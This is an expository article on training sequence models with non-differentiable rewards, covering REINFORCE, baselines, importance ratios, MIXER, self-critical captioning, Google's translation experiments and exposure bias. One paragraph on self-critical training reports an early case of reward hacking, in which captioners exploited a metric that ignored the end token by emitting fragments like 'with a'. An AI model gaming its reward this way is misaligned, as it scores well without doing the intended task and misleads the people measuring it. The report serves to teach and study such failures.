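# On-policy and off-policy training of sequence models with non-differentiable rewards

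## Training on reference outputs and training on scored samples

A sequence model produces its output one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the ones before it. Translation systems, image captioners, code generators and chatbots work this way. Engineers have two main ways to train one. The first is to show the model outputs that somebody else wrote and adjust it to make those outputs more probable. The second is to have the model generate its own outputs, score each one, and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The second method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards instead of worked examples. Since 2015, researchers have used it to train neural sequence models with rewards based on translation metrics, database query results, unit tests, human judgements and checked mathematical answers.

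Training on scored samples works with almost any score, including one from a program that returns only a number and no information about how to improve the output. The updates are noisy because each one depends on which outputs the model happened to sample, and training takes extra computation because the model has to generate those outputs before they can be scored.

### One token at a time

The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Write x for the input and y = (y₁, …, yₙ) for the output. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given x and whatever it has written so far. A random draw picks one, the model appends it, and the next step begins. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of the whole output:

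π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, the policy π is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. The symbol θ denotes the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers.

Maximum likelihood training takes a reference output w, such as a human translation, and changes θ so that π(w | x) rises. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

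loss = −log π(w | x) = −[log π(w₁ | x) + log π(w₂ | x, w₁) + … + log π(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

When the references are demonstrations of how a language model ought to behave, developers call the same procedure supervised fine-tuning.

Each term in the sum conditions on the reference's earlier tokens, not the model's. If the reference opens with "The cat sat" and the model would have begun "A dog", training still raises the probability of "sat" after "The cat". Researchers call this teacher forcing, and *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) traces it to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that conditioning on correct prefixes follows directly from maximising likelihood and factorising the output token by token. The worry about teacher forcing, called exposure bias, is that the trained model must continue from its own prefixes,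 including any mistakes in them.

Teacher forcing also takes little compute. In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, the whole reference goes in at once and a mask hides the later tokens from each position, as *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes, so a single pass yields every term of the loss. Generation has to proceed one token at a time, because the model needs token 50 before it can compute token 51. Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that computing the probability of a finished output is typically much faster than sampling one. This difference accounts for much of the extra compute needed to train on the model's own outputs.

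### Expected reward and its two obstacles

Suppose now that a score R(x, y) exists for any finished output. It might be a similarity to a human translation, or 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the average score of outputs that the model itself draws:

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y), summed over all possible outputs y

and then averaged over inputs. No reference output appears in the formula, although the score may use one.

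If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, J on a given input is p, the probability that one sample is correct. Researchers often also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Two models can have the same expected reward over a set of problems but very different pass@k. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@100 of 50%. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem in one sample also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@100 is practically 100%.

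Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the computation to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the final loss. Two things prevent backpropagation from the reward R to the parameters θ.

One non-differentiable step is the random draw of a token. The probabilities vary smoothly with θ, but the drawn token either stays the same or jumps to another. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that one cannot, in general, backpropagate through a random number generator. Suppose a unit outputs y = 1 with probability p and y = 0 otherwise, and the score is y². The expected score is p, so its slope with respect to p is 1. The average slope of the score with respect to y is 2p, which equals 1 only when p is one half. Williams found an exception for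 normal distributions, where a draw can be written as the mean plus the standard deviation times a standard normal random number, which is differentiable in both parameters. The draw of a token from a vocabulary has no such differentiable form.

The other obstacle is the score. A database, a compiler or a human judge takes in finished text and returns a number without a derivative. Such a reward would be non-differentiable even if text could vary smoothly, so a training method can use only the number.

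### The policy gradient

The way round both obstacles takes only a few lines of algebra. The score does not depend on θ once the output is fixed, so differentiating J touches only the probabilities:

∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

This is correct but useless as it stands. The sum runs over every possible output, far too many to list, and one cannot estimate it by sampling from the model either. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out, the expression is not an average under π, because no factor π(y | x) multiplies each term. A fact about logarithms supplies the missing factor. The derivative of log π is ∇π / π, and therefore

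∇π(y | x) = π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)

Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π

The gradient of the expected reward can be written as an average under the model's own distribution. We can estimate it by sampling outputs from the model, scoring them, multiplying each score by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and taking the mean. The reward is only a multiplier, so it doesn't need to be differentiable. The log-probability is the same sum over tokens as in maximum likelihood training, so ordinary backpropagation can compute its gradient.

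The same derivation covers a model that calls tools while generating its output, for instance by running code and reading the result before it continues. The probabilities of the tool's replies do not depend on θ, and Shen and colleagues show that the terms for these replies vanish from the gradient.

Estimates of this form are policy gradients. REINFORCE is the simplest of them, and Williams proved that, with a constant learning rate, its average update points in the same direction as the gradient of expected reward. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility", though Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suspects the acronym came first.

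Being right on average does not guarantee fast or reliable learning. One number multiplies the gradient of every token, so if a 500-token program fails because of one wrong character, the other 499 or so tokens get the same multiplier as the one with the error. Williams found the multi-step version especially slow for this reason, and reported that success often depended on choosing the reward carefully, since the more obvious choices tended to have false maxima. He also had no proof that the method converges to even a local maximum. In the simplest case, with two possible actions, the expected movement always favours the better action, yet there is some probability of settling permanently on the worse one. He compared this to a random walk with a drift, which can still end at the wrong barrier.

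### Subtracting a baseline

The standard way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline b, usually an estimate of the average reward, from the reward R before multiplying. The difference R − b is called the advantage. If an output scores 0.7 where the model usually gets 0.8, training then makes that output less probable instead of more.

It may seem odd that one can do this freely. The extra term that the baseline brings in is, on average,

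E[b ∇log π(y | x)] = b Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all outputs add up to one whatever θ is, and a constant has no gradient. The proof needs two conditions. First, b must not depend on the output that it multiplies, though it may depend on the input. Second, the samples must come from π itself: the cancellation in the middle works because the distribution that supplies the average is the one under the gradient sign. With samples from elsewhere and no correction, the extra term need not vanish, and the choice of baseline can change what the model learns.

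A common way to meet the first condition is to draw several outputs for one input and use the mean score of the others as each output's baseline. Including the output's own score technically breaks the condition, but Han and Hu show that with G samples this only multiplies the estimate by (G − 1)/G. With eight samples the factor is 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate can offset.

### An example with three outputs

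Suppose a model has three possible outputs for some input, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The first is the reference, the second is just as good but is not the reference, and the third is wrong. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each output, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The gradient of the reference's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. With respect to any other output's logit, the gradient is the negative of that output's probability. The gradient of expected reward with respect to each logit is the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. If the two good outputs earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, that average is 0.5.

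| Output | Probability | Reward | Gradient of expected reward | Gradient of log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Equally good alternative | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

Likelihood training lowers the probability of the good alternative only because it is not the reference output, whereas training on expected reward raises it. Expected reward also favors the alternative more strongly than the reference, because the model already produces the alternative more often.

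That is the usual argument for training on rewards, but the example also shows that likelihood training gains a lot from being given a right answer in advance. One step of size 1 along the likelihood gradient raises the total probability of a good output from 0.50 to 0.69, while the same step along the reward gradient raises it only to 0.59. The fall in the other good output's probability under likelihood training comes from the data as much as from the loss. If the training set gave the first and second outputs as references equally often, the average likelihood gradient would be (0.3, 0.2, −0.5) and both probabilities would rise.

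*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes a small experiment with the same structure. A network labelled images of handwritten digits, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. Supervised training used labels from one arbitrary choice among the many correct ones. Reward training scored only whether the parity was right, so the network could learn any valid set of answers.

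The REINFORCE estimate from a single sample depends on which of the three outputs the model draws. If it draws the reference, the estimate is (0.8, −0.3, −0.5), which equals the likelihood gradient. If it draws the alternative, the estimate is (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5). The wrong output has reward 0 and produces no update. The average of these estimates, weighted by each output's probability, is the (0.10, 0.15, −0.25) in the table, but no single estimate is close to it. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward changes the individual estimates but doesn't change their average. The wrong output now gives an estimate of exactly (0.10, 0.15, −0.25), and the variance, summed over the three logits, falls from 0.335 to 0.060.

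### Samples from another distribution

Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when they come from any other distribution, such as human writers, other models, or the same model one update ago. By this definition, much training described as on-policy is slightly off-policy. Large systems often use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients, and Han and Hu note that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters.

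Write μ for the sampling policy, the distribution that produced the samples. An average under π can be rewritten as an average under μ by giving each sample a weight:

∇J = E[ρ(y) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)], with y drawn from μ and ρ(y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

The weight ρ is the importance ratio. An output that is twice as likely under the current model π as under the sampling policy μ counts double. The correction is exact provided that μ gives some probability to every output that π can produce. If the only samples in the three-output example are copies of the reference, then ρ is 0.2 and the weighted gradient is (0.16, −0.06, −0.10). This update still lowers the probability of the good alternative, because weighting the samples cannot make up for an output that was never sampled.

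A worse problem is that small differences in token probabilities compound over long outputs, because the ratio for a sequence is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current model assigns every token a probability 1% higher than the sampling policy did, a 1,000-token output gets a weight of 1.01 to the power 1,000, or about 21,000. If every probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 0.00004.

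Real deviations go in both directions and partly cancel, which helps up to a point. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of the product of the token ratios, assuming the ratios are independent. If each has variance δ, the ratio for a sequence of H tokens has variance (1 + δ)^H − 1. Deviations of about 1% in random directions give δ = 0.0001, so the variance is a harmless 0.1 at 1,000 tokens and 1.7 at 10,000. With deviations of about 10%, δ is 0.01 and the variance at 1,000 tokens is again about 21,000. Whether the full ratio is usable therefore depends heavily on how far apart the two policies are and how long the outputs are.

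A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the batch size when all weights are the same. In a batch of 64 where one output has weight 21,000 and the others have weight 1, it is 1.006, so the other 63 samples have almost no effect. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in *Stable Asynchrony* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on competition mathematics with samples up to ten updates old. Even with the ratios capped at 8, the effective sample size collapsed, the policy then moved abruptly away from the one that had produced the samples, and both reward and test accuracy dropped sharply.

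Practical systems therefore tend to replace the full product with a weight that varies less, which introduces bias. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which weights each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone. In the 1% example, this weight is 1.01 everywhere. But it ignores how likely the current model was to reach that point in the text, and Han and Hu show that the resulting estimate is for a surrogate objective that tracks expected reward only while the two policies stay close. Zhang and colleagues prefer to multiply the ratios up to and including that token. This keeps the correction exact when each token has its own advantage and leaves out the noise from later tokens, although the weight is still about 145 at token 500 of the example. Another option is to drop the ratio altogether. According to *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable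 Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), this removes the variance due to large ratios but introduces a bias that is zero on-policy and grows with the mismatch.

### What is optimised, and who produced the samples

The source of the samples and the form of the training signal can be chosen separately, though people often treat them as a single choice between supervised learning on other people's outputs and reinforcement learning on the model's own. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organizes its survey mainly by where the samples come from and treats the form of the signal as secondary. Combining the two choices gives four cases.

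| | Samples from elsewhere (off-policy) | Samples from the current model (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood of chosen outputs** | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations | Draw eight answers per question, keep those that are correct and short enough, and fine-tune on them as if they were references (*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, 2026) |
| **Expected reward** | Policy gradient with importance ratios on samples from an older copy of the model (Huang and colleagues) | REINFORCE on freshly drawn and scored outputs |

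The rows differ less in the right-hand column than they appear to, because keeping the correct samples and discarding the rest is a way of scoring them. As Shenfeld and colleagues observe, REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline amounts to sampling from the model and fine-tuning on the correct answers. Filtering lacks the negative weights that a baseline gives to samples with below-average rewards, so it doesn't directly make wrong answers less likely.

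Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model's loss of older abilities when it learns a new task depends on training on-policy or on using wrong answers. They compared four methods on science questions. Two were on-policy and two used fixed data, and one method in each pair used wrong answers. The two on-policy methods behaved alike, as did the two fixed-data methods, so using wrong answers made little difference to how much the model forgot. The experiment covered only one task and one side effect, but it could separate the two explanations. A comparison of plain supervised fine-tuning with plain reinforcement learning, which differ in both respects, could not have done so.

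The distinction matters most for rewards that can be computed only by running the output. For example, checking whether a database query returns the right rows requires executing it, so training on that reward requires complete queries with scores. These queries can come from the current model, an earlier version of it, or a human analyst, since they are all scored the same way.

Outside samples can be indispensable. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, its pass@16 is 1.6%, so about 98% of 16-sample batches contain no correct answer. Every sample in those batches gets a reward of 0, so the policy gradient estimate is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A single correct solution from another source would provide a training signal. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that such a solution might not correct errors that arise only after the model's own earlier mistakes,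 on prefixes that no outside writer would have produced.

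## Optimising BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr: the first neural experiments

In 2015, researchers trained most neural systems for translation, summarisation and image captioning by maximum likelihood but evaluated them with automatic metrics that compare a finished output with human references. A group at Facebook AI Research proposed using these metrics as the reward. By the end of 2016, researchers at IBM had developed a simpler version for image captioning, and Google had tried the idea on its new translation system.

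### What the metrics count

All three metrics count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, the usual metric for translation, measures the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, for n from 1 to 4. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean and lowers the result if the output is too short. ROUGE-2, used for summaries, is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that appear in the output. CIDEr is the average cosine similarity between the n-gram counts of a caption and those of each reference (Liang, 2025, *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*). It gives less weight to n-grams that appear in many captions, so "a giraffe" counts for more than "on a".

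Suppose the reference is "a dog runs on the beach" and the output is "a dog runs on the sand". The fractions of the output's 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-grams that appear in the reference are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their geometric mean gives a BLEU of 0.76, or 76 on the hundred-point scale that papers usually use. ROUGE-2 is 4/5.

Suppose a small change in the parameters raises the probability of "beach" from 0.40 to 0.41, but "sand" is still the most likely word. A system that always picks the most likely word writes the same sentence and gets the same score. The score jumps to 1 only when "beach" overtakes "sand", so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The policy gradient avoids this problem by using the expected score of sampled outputs, which varies smoothly with their probabilities.

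### Two complaints about likelihood training

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, criticised likelihood training on two grounds. One was exposure bias, the mismatch between training on correct prefixes and generating from the model's own. A wrong word can create a prefix unlike any the model trained on, which makes another mistake more likely, and the errors accumulate. They illustrated this with four-word sentences from a two-word vocabulary. There are 15 possible prefixes from which the model must choose the next word, and training on a single reference covers four of them.

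The other complaint was that the loss is computed one word at a time, whereas the metric scores the whole output. Likelihood training has no way to treat "a dog runs on the sand" as a smaller error than "a blue of a" when neither matches the reference.

Exposure bias comes from the samples and the word-level loss from the objective, so a method can fix one and leave the other alone.

### Scheduled sampling

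Samy Bengio and colleagues had already proposed scheduled sampling as a remedy for exposure bias in 2015. Ranzato and colleagues call it Data as Demonstrator, or DAD. At each training step, the network randomly receives either the reference's previous word or its own previous prediction. Training starts with only reference words and gradually uses more predictions.

Scheduled sampling, however, always uses the next word of the reference as the target. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of the reference "I took a long walk". If the model has produced "I took a walk", the fifth target is still "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". The loss is also still computed word by word. Schmidt adds that mixing the model's predictions into its input violates the maximum likelihood framework that scheduled sampling starts from.

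### MIXER

REINFORCE addresses both problems because it trains on the model's own outputs and scores each complete output. But Ranzato and colleagues could not get it to converge in a reasonable time from randomly initialised parameters. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word headlines, and a random model has almost no chance of sampling one that gets a useful score.

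Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), therefore starts with ordinary likelihood training for 20 to 25 passes through the data. This greatly narrows the search. Perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, is close to 10,000 for a random model and about 50 for a good trained one.

The next stage keeps the likelihood loss for all but the last two or three words of each sentence. The model samples those last words itself, and REINFORCE updates it using the metric's score for the resulting sentence. Every five passes, the sampled part grows by another two or three words, until it covers practically the whole sentence. Early on, the model only has to finish a sentence that a person began. For translation, with sentences of up to 25 words and steps of three, the schedule adds 40 passes to the original 25.

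The baseline for each sampled word comes from a linear regression that predicts the final reward from the network's internal state, which reflects only the words so far. Ranzato and colleagues trained the regression to minimise squared error and did not backpropagate that error into the main network, to prevent feedback loops.

### Three tasks and a swap of metrics

The experiments were small by current standards. For summarisation, the network learned to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article, using 179,414 training pairs. The translation data were about 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talk subtitles, and the captioning data were about 80,000 MSCOCO images, each with five human captions. Every system in the table generated greedily, taking the most likely word at each step.

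| Task and metric | Likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest every time, but its gains seem to have different sources. In translation, scheduled sampling gained 2.38 points without any reward, compared with MIXER's 2.99, so most of MIXER's gain may have come from exposure to the model's own words. In summarisation, MIXER gained 3.21 points while scheduled sampling did worse than plain likelihood training. This suggests that the reward was responsible for MIXER's gain, although the misaligned targets could also explain why scheduled sampling did badly there.

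Ranzato and colleagues also tried a differentiable substitute for sampling, which feeds the network a weighted blend of its most likely words. It scored 12.78, 17.77 and 26.42 on the three tasks, which was no real improvement over likelihood training.

The clearest evidence that the reward mattered came from training two MIXER summarisers with the same procedure but different metrics.

| Training of the summariser | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
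|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 13.01 | 8.16 |
| MIXER, ROUGE-2 reward | 16.22 | 5.80 |
| MIXER, BLEU reward | 15.1 | 9.32 |

Training on each metric gave the best score on that metric. Training on BLEU also raised ROUGE-2, but training on ROUGE-2 pushed BLEU well below the likelihood model's score, probably because ROUGE-2 measures only how much of the reference the output covers, so superfluous words lower BLEU but not ROUGE-2. Both summarisers trained on their own samples, so exposure bias cannot explain the difference between them. Later work disputed how much the reward contributed to such gains in translation.

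MIXER also made generation faster. Systems of the time usually relied on beam search, which keeps the k best partial outputs at each step and takes about k times as long as greedy decoding, which keeps only one. On two of the three tasks, MIXER with greedy decoding beat the other methods even when they used beam search.

### The model's own best guess as the baseline

MIXER has to learn a baseline alongside the model. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) avoids this by generating two captions for each image, one by sampling and one greedily, and using the greedy caption's score as the baseline. Only samples that score higher than the greedy caption become more probable. Because the greedy caption doesn't depend on the sample, the gradient estimate remains correct on average. The method requires one extra generation per image.

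During the first epoch, most sampled captions scored well below the greedy captions, and the gradient was noisier than with a learned baseline. After that, it was generally less noisy.

The paper's headline result is a rise in CIDEr from 104.9 to 114.7 on the official MSCOCO evaluation server. But 104.9 was the score of the previous leader, a different system, and 114.7 belongs to an ensemble of four networks, so the training method is only one of the differences. Rennie and colleagues also scored a single network before and after reinforcement learning, with greedy generation throughout:

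| Training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr reward | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| BLEU reward | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| METEOR reward | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

ROUGE-L is a variant of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that both texts share in order, and METEOR combines precision and recall with a penalty for mismatched order. Again, training on each metric gave the best score on that metric. Only training on CIDEr came close to the best score on all four, while training on METEOR lowered the other three scores below their starting points. The likelihood model had already been trained with scheduled sampling, which took up to a quarter of its inputs from its own predictions, so the 15.4-point gain in CIDEr came on top of a partial remedy for exposure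 bias.

Most of that gain came from training on the metric, and a small part came from the new baseline. On the same network, MIXER reached 101.9 without a baseline and 104.9 with a learned one (the match with the old leaderboard score is a coincidence).

Rennie and colleagues also found that captioning did not need MIXER's gradual shift from references to samples. Sampling whole captions from the start was faster and worked as well or better. Pretraining still looks essential, as they started every run from a model trained on references. For one network, they cut this phase short to leave more variety in the early samples.

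Reinforcement learning also made the captions more predictable. Beam search had raised the likelihood-trained model's score from 90.9 to 94.0, but it did not improve the 106.3 reached with reinforcement learning. For an image of a boat beside a building, an ensemble trained by likelihood produced "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", with a typical word probability of about 0.29. After self-critical training, the ensemble produced "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building", with a typical word probability of about 0.82.

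The project also ran into an early case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. When the metric ignored the token that marks the end of a sentence, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains. The version of CIDEr in use had safeguards against gaming, but they did not prevent this. Counting the end token as a word solved the problem, because captions that broke off then lost points.

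Self-critical training remained a standard second stage for captioning systems. Liang compared it with GRPO, a newer method that uses the average score of several samples as the baseline and limits how much the model can change. Starting from a likelihood-trained model with a CIDEr score of 84.3, self-critical training reached 97.6 and GRPO reached 100.0. GRPO needed five epochs and self-critical training needed twenty, but GRPO sampled five captions per image instead of one, so the total number of sampled captions was similar. Liang also found that validation scores sometimes collapsed suddenly during self-critical training.

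### Higher BLEU without better ratings at Google

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports a much larger test, with 36 million English–French sentence pairs and 5 million English–German pairs. Google's engineers trained each model to convergence by maximum likelihood, then refined it with a policy gradient. BLEU works poorly on single sentences because it was designed for whole test sets, so the engineers used a variant, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision and recall. For the sentence about the dog, 14 of 18 n-grams match, so GLEU is 0.78. The engineers drew 15 samples per sentence, subtracted the mean reward from each sample's reward, and kept a small likelihood term in the loss for stability. For English–French, the likelihood phase took about six days on 96 GPUs and the refinement about three more.

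The refinement raised average BLEU for single English–French models from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German it fell slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60, although the score on the development set had risen by about 0.4.

Better decoding could have produced part of the French gain. With a plain beam search, reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score on development data from 30.3 to 32.0, a gain of 1.7 points. After the engineers tuned the search to correct for length and for untranslated source words, the model trained only on likelihood scored 31.4 and the model refined with reinforcement learning scored 32.2, a gain of 0.8 points.

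Human raters then compared ensembles of eight models on 500 English–French sentences, using a scale from 0 to 6.

| English–French system | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points, but the human rating did not rise. The engineers suggested that the sample was too small, that raters cannot perceive so slight a gain, or that BLEU does not match what people value in a translation. The move from the phrase-based to the neural system had raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59, so a rough estimate at the same rate is that 0.81 points of BLEU would raise the rating by about 0.14. An effect that small might be hard to detect in 500 sentences, so the test does not rule out an improvement in quality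 from reinforcement learning. However, the result gave Google little reason to spend three more days on training, and the engineers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data.

### How much exposure bias matters

None of these experiments measured exposure bias directly. Schmidt argued in 2019 that nobody had separated it from poor generalisation, and that better test scores were the only evidence that a remedy had reduced it. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reported that language models lose a limited amount of quality when they continue from their own text, and that the loss does not grow with the length of the prefix. The models tended to recover from bad prefixes by themselves.

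Other work found larger effects under particular conditions. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compared likelihood training with minimum risk training, which optimises the expected score over a handful of sampled translations. For a model trained on medical texts, minimum risk training made no difference on other medical texts. On legal texts, subtitles and other unfamiliar material, it cut the share of hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source) from 33% to 26%. On this unfamiliar material, the likelihood-trained model gave random sentences about the same probability as the correct translation after the first few words. This may explain the difference, because the model had little chance of recovering from a bad start.

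*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) concluded that errors accumulate and reduce text quality. Perplexity doesn't measure this because it is computed on correct prefixes. An alternative is to compare the model with a stronger teacher, both on prefixes the teacher wrote and on prefixes the model wrote. *DistillLens* (2026) attributes the excess divergence on the model's own prefixes to exposure bias. If total divergence over 100 tokens is 20 on the teacher's prefixes and 30 on the model's own, the excess is 50%. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that process images and text, and found that the gap widened as outputs grew longer.

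One pessimistic argument is that if each token is wrong with probability e, an output of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.00004. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this assumes errors are independent, whereas a transformer can attend to everything it has written, and error rates sometimes fall later in a text.

Large language models do show a related weakness across the turns of a conversation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, with one new word per turn. They then made a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even though a model still got credit for adding correctly to a wrong total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters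 were nearly perfect when the record was clean, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found a similar effect when Qwen3-8B kept a simple count. Without interference, the model made no counting error in 8,000 steps. When Serval added 10 to one of its past answers, it continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the correct count before each message, it returned to the correct count within two steps.

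Sinha and colleagues did not see the effect in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to reason, and it may have made them aim for a correct result instead of a plausible continuation, much as Ranzato and colleagues had hoped. But the models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the record, which involves no training, also reduced the effect in models without such reasoning.

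## The dispute over whether reward drove the gains in machine translation

In Google's experiments, reinforcement learning raised BLEU without improving human ratings. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the reward contributed to the higher scores at all. They argued that one popular method did not optimise expected reward, and that REINFORCE was too slow to correct most translation errors. They also found that a reward carrying no information worked about as well as BLEU.

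### Minimum risk training

The popular method was minimum risk training, which Franz Och proposed in 2003 and a group led by Shiqi Shen adapted to neural translation in 2016. For each source sentence, the model samples a small set S of translations. Training then treats S as if it contained every possible translation, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one within it:

Q(y) = π(y | x)^α / Σ π(y′ | x)^α, summed over all y′ in S

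The objective is to maximise the average reward under Q. The exponent α controls how evenly Q weights the sampled translations. When α is near 0, the weights are almost equal.

A translation can now gain weight only at the expense of others in the sample, whereas under expected reward it can take probability from any translation at all. Differentiating the average reward gives

gradient = α Σ Q(y) [R(x, y) − R̄] ∇log π(y | x), summed over S, where R̄ is the average reward under Q

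The rescaling therefore acts as a built-in baseline, but it also introduces a bias. With α = 1, a translation's probability counts twice, first in how often the model samples it and again in the weight Q, whereas in REINFORCE it counts once.

Choshen and colleagues proved that minimum risk training does not always maximize expected reward. Their example is a model with one parameter, θ, and three outputs, which have probabilities θ, 2θ² and 1 − θ − 2θ² and rewards 1, 0 and 0.5. Expected reward is highest at θ = 0.25, but minimum risk training with α = 1 and two samples settles at about θ = 0.295.

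The loss in this example is small, with an expected reward of 0.5605 instead of 0.5625. The bias also shrinks as α approaches 0, because Q becomes uniform and the double counting disappears. If repeated samples count separately, the gradient is then the ordinary policy gradient with the group's mean reward as baseline, multiplied by a constant. Choshen and colleagues describe α = 0.005 as a common setting, so typical systems were probably much closer to maximising expected reward than the counterexample suggests.

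### Probability gathers on likely tokens

To test REINFORCE, Choshen and colleagues simulated only the last layer of a translation system, which picks one token from a vocabulary of 30,715. They took the starting logits from a trained transformer. The reward was 2 for the one correct token, 1 for the ten tokens most likely at the start, and 0 for all others.

Within 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the estimated length of a real training run. These conditions were favorable, since the reward had no noise and the learning rate was 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value.

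This happens because the average update to a token's logit scales with the token's probability. Given the same advantage, the logit of a token with probability 0.3 moves 300 times faster on average than that of a token with probability 0.001. Probability therefore became concentrated on tokens that were already likely, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. Entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread, fell from 3 to about 0.001, so the model ended up choosing the same token almost every time.

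Some of this drop in entropy occurred even when every token received the same reward of 1. A single update lowered average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85, although the expected gradient of a constant reward is zero. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Sampling the likelier token raises its logit by 0.2 times the step size, and sampling the other token lowers the likelier token's logit by 0.8 times the step size. These changes cancel over many samples, but the rise happens four times as often as the fall. A translation system rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, and in five samples there is a 33% chance that it draws only the likelier token.

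### The same gain from a constant reward

Choshen and colleagues then trained a real German–English system with BLEU as the reward. Its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they replaced BLEU with a constant reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72.

The trained model's distributions had become more concentrated, and the reference token had moved from second to first place in some contexts. Lower ranks changed little. This matched the simulation, and it meant that training could not correct most mistakes. In about half of the contexts where the original model's top-ranked token was wrong, the reference token ranked fourth or lower.

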